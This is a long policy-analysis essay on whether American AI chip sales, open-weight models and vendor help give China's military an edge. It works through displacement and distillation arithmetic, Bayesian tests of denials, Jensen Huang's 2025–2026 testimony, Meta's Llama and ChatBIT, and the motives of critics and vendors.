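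A percentage of national computing power says little about military capability, but it can give a rough idea of the time saved. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If a Chinese laboratory's training compute rose by a share s, the laboratory would move ahead on that trend by:

months gained = 12 × ln(1 + s) ÷ ln 5

A 3 percent increase in the chip supply is worth about a week, a 33 percent increase about two months, and a doubling about five months. These figures assume that each laboratory receives extra chips in proportion to the chips it already has. A government that gave them all to one company could achieve more, but so far the chips appear to be spread out. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. That many chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 12 days, but would need four years to do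 as many operations as Grok 4's training run.

### Chips that civilian buyers release

American chips can help the PLA even if the PLA never uses them. Suppose Alibaba planned to buy 13,000 Ascend 910Cs but instead buys 10,000 H200s, which can do the same amount of arithmetic. Huawei can then sell the 13,000 Ascends to someone else, possibly the PLA. End-use checks cannot prevent this displacement, because it can happen even if Alibaba keeps every promise it made about its H200s.

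The number of chips that reach the military this way is:

chips released to the military = H200s sold × 1.32 × r × m

H200s can free Huawei chips for the military by replacing them in civilian use. An H200 has 1.32 times the processing performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C, so each H200 used as a replacement would free about 1.32 Ascends. If 30 percent of 82,000 H200s replaced Ascends, and the military took 1 percent of the Ascends this freed, it would get about 320. Both percentages are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of either.

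Those 320 chips could run a chatbot for most of the PLA, but they would be uplift only if the PLA could not have had them otherwise. Displacement matters only if the military would otherwise be short of domestic chips. Huawei's output in 2026 is about 1.5 million chips, and a government that gives the army priority could easily supply it with 320. The PLA would be more likely to run short if it wanted tens of thousands. The million cyber agents described earlier would need chips equal to 80,000 H100s, about 9 percent of Huawei's annual output by Epoch AI's estimate. Taking that many from civilian companies would slow their work, and importing American chips to replace them would make the choice easier.

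For American chips to free Chinese ones for the PLA, civilian companies must also buy fewer Chinese chips as a result. If they want every chip they can get, as the threefold rise in grey-market prices suggests, r may be close to zero. The H200s then add to total computing power, but the companies still compete with the PLA for Huawei's chips. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips in inference also lowers r, because companies then use H200s mostly for training, which Ascends do badly. An H200 may instead free an older Nvidia chip. That could suit the PLA better, since its tenders have often specified A100s and H800s, and selling such chips inside China is legal.

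Displacement also fails if Huawei responds to lost orders by making fewer chips, because no chips are then freed for the PLA. It fails too if the PLA's programs depend on Nvidia's software, although many PLA requests already specify domestic technology.

Less powerful American products could free up more Huawei chips than the H200 does. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which need no special licence, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is almost 15 times the value of the Hopper sales Nvidia recorded in the October quarter. If the companies use these cards for inference, the cards would do the work that Beijing wants Chinese chips to do. The orders may not all be delivered, but an assessment of displacement that covers only the H200 would miss any Huawei chips these cards free up.

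### How long a withheld model keeps its edge

For models, the substitute is usually the best open-weight model that the PLA can download. A closed model gives its users an edge only until an open-weight model can do the same work, so the value of withholding it depends on how long that takes. In mid-2025, AI Frontiers judged that Chinese and American models were about equal on standard tests, even though American companies had far more computing power. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months. The gap may be larger on military tasks than on public tests, because developers tune their models for the public tests.

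Suppose the lag is six months, and an army takes two years to build any new model into its planning software. The army would have the improved software after 24 months with access to the closed model, and after 30 months without it. That six-month delay is small compared with the time the army spends on data, testing and training. If the model only summarises reports, a version that is six months older is usually good enough. Six months could matter more in cyber operations, because attackers can exploit the flaws a new model finds until defenders repair them.

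Withholding a model also achieves nothing if the military would not have used it. The PLA is unlikely to send war plans to an American company's servers. It is more likely to benefit from a closed American model through distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers.

Distillation is cheap. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each contain 2 billion tokens, which would cost $20,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token, so teaching a 70-billion-parameter model with these answers would require:

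6 × 70 billion × 2 billion = 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations

Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed could do this in about a day and a half. A PLA laboratory would therefore not need a large cluster to copy useful behaviors from a stronger model, such as laying out a plan or checking code.

But a copy made this way is usually incomplete. A few million answers cannot cover everything the stronger model can do, and the smaller model may imitate good answers without being able to solve new problems. The stronger model's developer can also block suspicious accounts, limit the number of questions or hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer has never released, so an unreleased model may stay ahead for longer than one that anyone can pay to use.

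Analysts should avoid counting distillation twice. If Chinese developers already distil American models, the measured lag includes whatever they gained from it, and subtracting a few more months for distillation would make the edge look shorter than it is. Stricter access rules could lengthen the lag. Analysts could estimate by how much if they compared how long rivals took to match models with loose access and models with strict access. The estimate would be rough, because developers tend to protect their strongest models most, and these would take longer to match anyway.

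### Does selling chips slow Huawei?

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales weaken China's baseline in the long run, because Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing programs for Nvidia's software, and Huawei will miss out on revenue and experience. This is plausible, since a laboratory that never has to use Huawei's Ascend chips has little reason to help fix their software. Epoch AI explains that leading AI laboratories help a chipmaker by pushing its products to their limits and exposing faults, and that export controls direct more of this work to Huawei.

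The argument requires American sales to take customers from Huawei, and there is little sign that they do. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposed the sales, predicted that they would add to China's supply and do little to slow its drive for self-sufficiency. If memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, and other buyers are waiting, a lost order from Alibaba does not reduce Huawei's output.

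If a shortage of parts limits Huawei's output, American sales don't reduce that output, but they can release Huawei chips to the military. If a shortage of customers limits it instead, the sales do reduce output, and few chips are released. So a critic who claims a large displacement effect can't also assume that Huawei would cut production. Nor can a supporter dismiss displacement because Huawei's order book is full and then claim that American sales will take away its orders. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly through 2028, so sales that don't hurt Huawei today might hurt it later.

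McGuire thought China's refusal to import the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But in November 2026, Beijing was still holding back most H200s, even though it had won permission to buy them and its companies badly wanted them. Beijing now seems more likely to be protecting Huawei's market, though it may also be bargaining. If it rations American chips whenever they threaten Huawei, Washington can't use them to make China dependent, as supporters of the sales had hoped. The rationing also kept sales far below the level opponents had warned about.

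Others argue that the controls backfire by forcing China to become self-sufficient. Huawei's output grew from about 507,000 chips in 2024 to roughly 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. But Huawei also used foreign dies and memory on a large scale in these years, so the growth partly reflects stockpiling and smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the 2026 chips still depend on foreign memory.

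The answer also depends on the type of control. A ban on chip sales creates customers for Huawei, while a ban on sales of chipmaking machines limits what Huawei can make for them. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits, in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC would then probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. If that is right, the machine controls lowered China's baseline a great deal, even if the chip controls helped Huawei somewhat.

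McGuire argues that the controls work because Huawei is far behind Nvidia. By his account, Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. There is good evidence for the gap, but the controls did not cause all of it. TSMC is also ahead of Samsung and Intel, even though both can buy the best machines, and Nvidia had a long lead in software before 2022. In AI Frontiers' alternative history, SMIC is still in second place.

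The gap in chips has produced a much smaller gap in models. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that the chip controls had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models, but may have made it harder to serve them to many users. DeepSeek, for example, had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1. Limited serving capacity would affect a military with a few thousand important users less than a company with millions of customers. The controls may therefore hold back China's AI industry more than its military.

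On military advantage, the Institute for Progress argues in another analysis that H200s use factory capacity that could make better chips for American customers, so each export deprives the United States of more computing power than China gains. This depends on factories being full. CNAS quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, so the assumption was reasonable in early 2026. The argument would no longer hold if capacity caught up with demand, and it wouldn't apply to chips already in a Hong Kong warehouse.

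Better data on Huawei could settle much of this dispute. Huawei is short of parts if its monthly output rises and falls with memory deliveries, and short of customers if unsold chips pile up when H200s arrive. Nvidia's halt in shipments provides another test. If H200 sales were slowing Huawei, companies that had been receiving the chips should order more Ascends in 2027, and assign more programmers to Huawei's software, than similar companies that never received any. Analysts would have to allow for Beijing's instructions to buy Chinese, which could produce the same pattern.

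To test whether controls spur self-sufficiency, analysts could take apart new Ascend chips, as they did with the 910C, and record how many contain Chinese dies and memory. To test whether selling H200s to civilian companies frees up Ascend chips for the PLA, they would have to look at the PLA's purchases. If its tenders for Ascends fail or deliveries take months when H200s are scarce, but the tenders succeed when civilian companies have plenty of H200s, the PLA is competing with those companies for Ascends. If the PLA gets its Ascends promptly in both cases, American sales are not freeing up chips that it lacked.

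## How should a vendor's denial be tested?

A company accused of helping a foreign military usually replies with a denial claim, a statement that the military does not use its product, does not need it or would gain nothing from it. The denial should be considered because the company knows its product and customers better than most critics do. But the company has money at stake, and a single sentence of its denial can combine several claims that need different evidence.

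An assessor can test a denial in four steps:

1. Split it into separate claims.
2. Write down what evidence would refute each claim.
3. Ask what the speaker was in a position to know, and what the speaker gains if people believe the claim.
4. Compare the claim with records that come from neither the vendor nor its accusers.

| Claim | What would refute it | What a chip vendor can know | Where to check |
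|---|---|---|---|
| "They do not use it" | One confirmed military use | Little, once a chip has been resold | Technical papers, contracts, captured equipment |
| "They cannot rely on it" | A unit that depends on it despite the risk of losing supply | How secure the supply is, but not what the military plans | Tenders, maintenance contracts |
| "They do not need it" | A military job that the available substitutes cannot do | How its chips compare with rivals' chips | Performance tests, estimates of rivals' output |
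| "They would gain nothing" | A fair comparison in which staff do better with it than with their best substitute | Almost nothing | Trials and exercises |
| "None was diverted" | One chip in a forbidden place | Its own sales, repair requests and software logs | Prosecutions, seizures, inspections |

An army that can manage without a chip may still do better with it, so evidence that the army doesn't need the chip doesn't show that the chip gives it no advantage. A single smuggled chip disproves the claim that "none was diverted" but hardly matters to a military, so once somebody has found a case, it is more useful to ask how many there are.

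Some denials, such as "We take compliance seriously", fail at the second step because nothing could refute them. Others describe what the speaker believes. "We do not believe our customers divert chips" can be true even if customers divert thousands, and only evidence of what the company believed could refute it.

### What "we have seen no evidence" is worth

The value of this common denial depends on how likely the company would have been to see the evidence if there were any. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact:

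P(diversion | silence) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of diversion before considering what the company reports, d is the probability that its monitoring would catch a diversion, and "silence" means the company reports none. The formula assumes the company never reports a diversion that did not happen.

The steps are easier to follow with whole numbers. Imagine 200 vendors, and suppose that smugglers have diverted chips from 100 of them, so that the odds for any one vendor are even. If monitoring catches diversion one time in five, 20 of those 100 vendors find out and 80 see nothing. The 100 vendors without a diversion also see nothing. In total, 180 vendors can honestly report no evidence, and 80 of them have had chips diverted:

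80 ÷ (80 + 100) ≈ 44%

If monitoring catches diversion nine times in ten, only 10 of the 100 affected vendors see nothing:

10 ÷ (10 + 100) ≈ 9%

The same honest denial therefore lowers the probability of diversion from 50 percent to 44 percent if the vendor's monitoring is weak, and to 9 percent if it is strong. An analyst who started at 90 percent should come down only to 88 percent with the weak monitoring, and to 47 percent with the strong.

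A vendor may also find evidence of diversion and keep quiet to protect its financial interest. If its monitoring catches nine diversions in ten but it would admit only half of what it finds, 55 of the 100 affected vendors report nothing, and the probability that diversion occurred despite a denial is 55 ÷ 155, or 35 percent.

Finding no illicit shipments is better evidence against a large trade than against a small one. Monitoring that catches one shipment in five would miss all of ten separate shipments only about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). But this assumes that the chance of catching each shipment is independent of the others. A vendor that never looks past its first buyer will miss every resale, however many there are.

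### Huang's statements of 2025

In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a remark that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) later criticized. He argued that Nvidia's newest systems, at nearly two tons, were too heavy to carry off in a backpack, and that buyers policed themselves because they wanted to keep buying.

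Neither reason is strong. The first relies on the weight of a full rack, but a standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and two of those would have been enough for the PLA laboratory that requested sixteen chips. Smugglers also don't need to hide a server if the paperwork names a false buyer. The second reason applies to a large cloud company that orders every quarter, but not to a shell company set up to buy once.

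There was also evidence by then. In her opening statement to the Senate in December 2026, transcribed in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Warren pointed out that smuggling had already been a front-page story in the New York Times. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that its government thought likely to contain Nvidia chips. None of this proved how many chips had reached China, but the claim of "no evidence" was wrong as stated.

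A more charitable reading is that Nvidia itself had found no evidence. The value of that finding depends on how hard the company had looked. It sold mostly to computer makers and did not see most of the later sales, so its chance of catching a diversion was probably closer to one in five than to nine in ten. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, the same month Huang spoke. It is unclear whether he knew of the inquiry. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to Nvidia. Such letters are useful evidence because they are dated and were not written for a hearing.

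Huang told CNN in July 2025 that the PLA could not rely on American chips and that it did not need them. The first claim is about the PLA's choices and the second is about its alternatives, so evidence of smuggling does not by itself refute either.

The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. The US government had cut off China's supply of the A100 and H100 in 2022, their slower replacements in 2023 and the H20 in April 2025. A Chinese engineer who had designed a weapon around Nvidia's current product would have lost the supply each time. Chinese officials also distrusted the chips. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, which Nvidia said did not exist. Many PLA procurement requests also specify domestic technology.

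Armies sometimes use a rival's technology, although Huang compared the PLA to the American military and said that neither would build on the other's. In 2022 the Pentagon discovered that a magnet in its F-35 fighter contained a Chinese alloy. It stopped accepting the aircraft for about a month, then granted a waiver. In June 2025, a month before Huang spoke, Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone called the V2U carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small AI module for robots and drones. Russia had been under American export controls for more than three years and evidently considered an unreliable supply better than none.

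China has better chips of its own than Russia does, so the drone is only modest evidence about the PLA. But it does refute the principle that no army will depend on a supplier that can cut it off. The PLA probably avoids such dependence for weapons that must stay in production for decades, but not for its laboratories, since PLA units have repeatedly asked for Nvidia chips by name.

The second claim, that the PLA does not need the chips, is right for small jobs but much more doubtful for the largest ones, as the estimates of China's supply suggest. It also has to be consistent with Huang's arguments for selling the chips. A senator at the hearing quoted him as saying on a May 2025 earnings call that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad" (third hour, also transcribed by Decoding Fox News). That argument is compatible with China having good substitutes.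 But the hope that Chinese developers will stay dependent on American technology makes sense only if American chips are noticeably better.

Nvidia can hold both positions if Chinese chips are good enough for military work but not for the most demanding civilian work. That distinction roughly holds for drones and for chatbots used in military headquarters. It is less convincing for a frontier model, because soldiers and civilians can use the same one.

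### What Huang said under oath

On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. He was back in charge of Nvidia after resigning in November over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. According to a summary by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips, was not familiar with military uses of his technology, and would defer to the government on such uses.

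His earlier argument about supply risk needs no inside knowledge, so these answers don't affect it. But he evidently had no special information about the PLA, so his statement that he is unaware of military use is very weak evidence that there is none. Suppose the probability of PLA use is 50 percent, and he would have had a one in twenty chance of hearing about it. His not having heard lowers that probability only to about 49 percent.

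PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. These totals are a poor measure of evasion, because lawmakers also asked about his private life and could repeat questions. The subjects of those answers are more informative. He did not know or recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. He said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. An assessor who wants to know what Nvidia knew should therefore give more weight to Teter's testimony and the compliance team's emails than to what Huang remembers.

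Huang's critics draw incompatible conclusions from the same claim of ignorance. Warren says he lied, which would mean he knew the truth. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that if Huang answered truthfully, there was "absolutely a willful blindness". Mast's accusation matters more for export law, which does not excuse an exporter that deliberately fails to ask. But a poor memory two years later doesn't show that anyone avoided asking at the time.

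Huang had changed his position on smuggling by then. He told the House committees that he had seen reports of it and did not deny it, but would not say whether he stood by his 2025 remark. Two days later Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether smuggling was taking place, and Huang replied, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He attributed this to "sources of leakages" in the supply chain between Nvidia and the data centres, according to the transcript from Decoding Fox News.

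This admission went against his commercial interest, which normally makes a statement more credible. By December 2026, though, he had little to lose by making it, because prosecutors had already brought smuggling cases. The admission refutes the claim that no chips were diverted, but it doesn't show military use, since most smuggled chips may well go to civilian companies.

Huang still denied that Nvidia's own customers were to blame. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he had "great confidence" that they do not send chips to China. The prosecution of employees of Supermicro, an Nvidia customer, is a reason for less confidence, even though the charges are against individuals, not the company. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that, at the same hearing, Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing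 power, possibly to the Chinese military. Huang replied that those users were "not my customers", and that knowing one's end users was a real problem. He is probably right, but a company that cannot identify its end users is not in a good position to rule out diversion.

### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia defends itself on legal, practical and policy grounds. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate, covers most of this defence.

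The legal part of the denial is the claim that Nvidia has complied with export controls. Huang wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. He also said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was diverting or would divert them to China. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

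To prevent diversion, Nvidia has a global team that evaluates sales, checks customers and looks for warning signs, and it has deployed Fleet Intelligence, software that helps to detect smuggling. It has added a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls, and its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Huang wrote that smuggling is too complex for any one company to stop, and offered to share information with the government. He admitted that until recently he had not seen clearly enough how Nvidia fitted into geopolitics.

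Huang's policy argument is that sales serve American interests. He wants the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology, and he wants the United States to get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. He told senators that suppliers should be free to compete abroad with older generations of chips where the government permits it. Curi reports that Huang argued in his written statement to the House that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei grow and spread Chinese technological influence. Huang accepted that national security must determine which sales the government permits. He also agreed that advanced chips need strong licensing rules, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

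Nvidia may well have obeyed the law, but its main denial is hard to test because it states what Huang believes about what people at Nvidia believed. The denial could be true even if a customer diverted every chip it bought, as long as nobody at Nvidia suspected it, or Huang didn't know that anybody did. The question to check is whether anyone at Nvidia had good reason to suspect a customer before a sale, and the evidence is in the company's compliance files.

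The Justice Department also reported no evidence, so the value of its statement depends on how thoroughly it has looked. Huang told Warren that he did not recall any federal official questioning him about smuggling. The lack of evidence counts strongly in Nvidia's favour if investigators have read the company's emails and interviewed the people who approved the sales, but only weakly if they have not.

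Huang's wording about Megaspeed changed within two days. In his House statement, he said that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China "to the best of my knowledge" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). In his Senate statement, he wrote that he "did not believe" it was diverting chips, mentioned recent media reports and promised to keep investigating. The Senate wording no longer makes a claim about Megaspeed, only about what Huang used to think.

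The change may reflect honest doubt. In late November, some of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former head. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Serial numbers could settle whether the Shanghai chips are ones that Nvidia's customers sold to Megaspeed. Warren recalled that Huang had once said he counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, but even a perfect count would only show where the chips were that day.

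New job titles and committees show effort but not results. It would be more useful to know how many sales the compliance team has refused, and how many chips from approved sales later turned up in China. Fleet Intelligence could help more, because it raises the chance of catching a diversion and so makes a future report of "no evidence" more credible. Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries may not accept it. Most buyers with something to hide will probably refuse it, so Nvidia could treat a refusal as a warning sign.

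Even full compliance would not show that Nvidia's sales give the PLA no uplift, because the export rules do not measure uplift.

### Meta and the ChatBIT chatbot

Meta faced a simpler accusation in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted its open-weight Llama model for military use. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute. In a paper published that June, they described further training an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it to answer questions and support decisions.

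Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It added that one outdated version of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

The first part of the reply is true but does not deny that the PLA used Llama. Meta's licence forbids military use, which gives law-abiding companies a reason not to use the model that way. But Meta has no practical way to enforce the licence once someone has downloaded the weights, so a Chinese military laboratory has almost no reason to comply.

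The second part is a claim about uplift, and it is probably right for this model, though not for the reason Meta gave. A country's total spending does not show what a particular laboratory could have used instead. A better reason is that the researchers could have built much the same chatbot from a Chinese model. By September 2023, Alibaba and another Chinese company, Baichuan, had both released open-weight models of about the same size. Both were trained on far more Chinese text than Llama 2, Meta's current generation at the time, whose training data was only about 0.1 percent Chinese. However, some Chinese developers had borrowed from Llama's published design, so American openness may also have raised the baseline.

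The paper behind the accusation is good evidence that military researchers tried Llama, but weak evidence of anything further. It reported that ChatBIT did better than some other models, but it did not establish that any unit used ChatBIT or that officers made better decisions with it.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. A company should be able to explain why its model would be useful to one army but irrelevant to another. Meta could have said that the American agencies would get newer versions and help from contractors. But the PLA could download the newer versions too, so an argument that relies on the model being outdated would not apply to the next release.

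### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

In January 2026 Moolenaar made a different allegation, based on documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia. He wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently in 2024, and that the PLA had since begun to use those models. He acknowledged that there had been no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped DeepSeek, and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary commercial customer.

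Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. Both claims repeat ones from July 2025, and neither addresses Moolenaar's allegation, which was about help with a model. A military unit that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights can run them on Huawei chips without depending on Nvidia.

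The allegation also combines claims of very different strength. Nvidia's own documents are good evidence that its engineers helped DeepSeek, and procurement requests are good evidence that PLA units want DeepSeek's models. It is less clear how much the help improved the models. According to the documents, training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours with Nvidia's help, but nobody has published an estimate of how many it would have taken without that help.

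Suppose the help saved a fifth of the computing. This figure is invented, and DeepSeek's engineers deserve much of the credit for the model's efficiency. Without Nvidia, the training would have taken:

2.788 million ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3.485 million chip-hours

The difference is about 697,000 chip-hours, or two more weeks on 2,000 chips. If that were the only effect, the PLA would have received the same model two weeks later without Nvidia's help. The help could have mattered more if DeepSeek would otherwise have given up on a difficult method, or if it reused what it learned in later models. Nvidia's support records and the dates of DeepSeek's design decisions could show whether either happened. Moolenaar's letter establishes that Nvidia is connected to a model the PLA wants, but not how much the PLA benefited.

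### Interests on both sides

Nvidia gains from sales to China, so it has a motive to play down the danger. That is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false. If a vendor would issue the same denial whether or not anyone had diverted its chips, the denial is not evidence for or against diversion, and an analyst who started at even odds should stay at even odds.

The same arithmetic applies to accusers. Suppose there are 100 true cases of military uplift and 100 false ones. If a critic would raise the alarm in 80 of the true cases and 40 of the false ones, two-thirds of the alarms would be correct. If the critic would raise it in only 10 of the false cases, about 89 percent would be correct. An alarm from a critic who would raise it in every case gives no information about whether a particular case is true.

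Legislators often want a particular law passed. In the press release that accompanied the House transcript, Moolenaar and Mast called on Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year. Scott told Huang that three of his colleagues had bills that belonged in the annual defence act. In his opening statement, published by Hendrix, Scott promised a "quest for facts" after declaring that national security "was jeopardized". This is a reason to read the full transcript as well as the excerpts the committee selected, and to separate Warren's count of chips sold from her conclusion that Huang lied. The lawmakers may still be right about smuggling, and Huang has since agreed with them that it happens.

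Government agencies have interests on both sides of this dispute. A defence department has a stronger case for its budget if it describes a serious threat. The White House has an interest in playing down the threat from the H200 sales, because it approved them and the government takes a quarter of the proceeds. Its estimate of Huawei's output rose sharply around the time it needed to justify the sales, though the higher estimate may still be more accurate.

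Research institutes depend on funders who may already have a view. CSET started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which has also supported Epoch AI. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic. The grant-maker has long treated advanced AI as a possible source of catastrophe, so its grantees may be more inclined to look for danger.

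One way to check an institute for bias is to see whether it publishes results that weaken its supposed side's case. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is higher than most independent ones, which supports Nvidia's argument that China has substitutes. CSET's researchers acknowledged that they could not tell from their procurement data how widely the PLA uses American chips. These are good signs, although an institute can still shape a debate by choosing which questions to study.

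AI laboratories gain more directly from limits on their rivals. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies whose models are cheaper, and while supply is short, every chip sold to China is one an American laboratory cannot buy. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He named no task, quantity or substitute, so the comparison is no easier to test as a claim about uplift than "we take compliance seriously". But Anthropic also buys a great deal of Nvidia computing, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it, so offending Nvidia could cost it money.

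Anthropic and Nvidia had already argued about smuggling in the spring of 2025. Anthropic, which was calling for tighter controls, wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as tall tales. Chinese customs officers had caught a woman in 2022 with about 200 processors under a false belly, but these were ordinary computer processors, not AI chips. Nvidia was therefore wrong to dismiss the story, although it wasn't the evidence about AI chips that Anthropic presented it as. Anyone could have found both mistakes by reading the customs report, without comparing the companies' motives.
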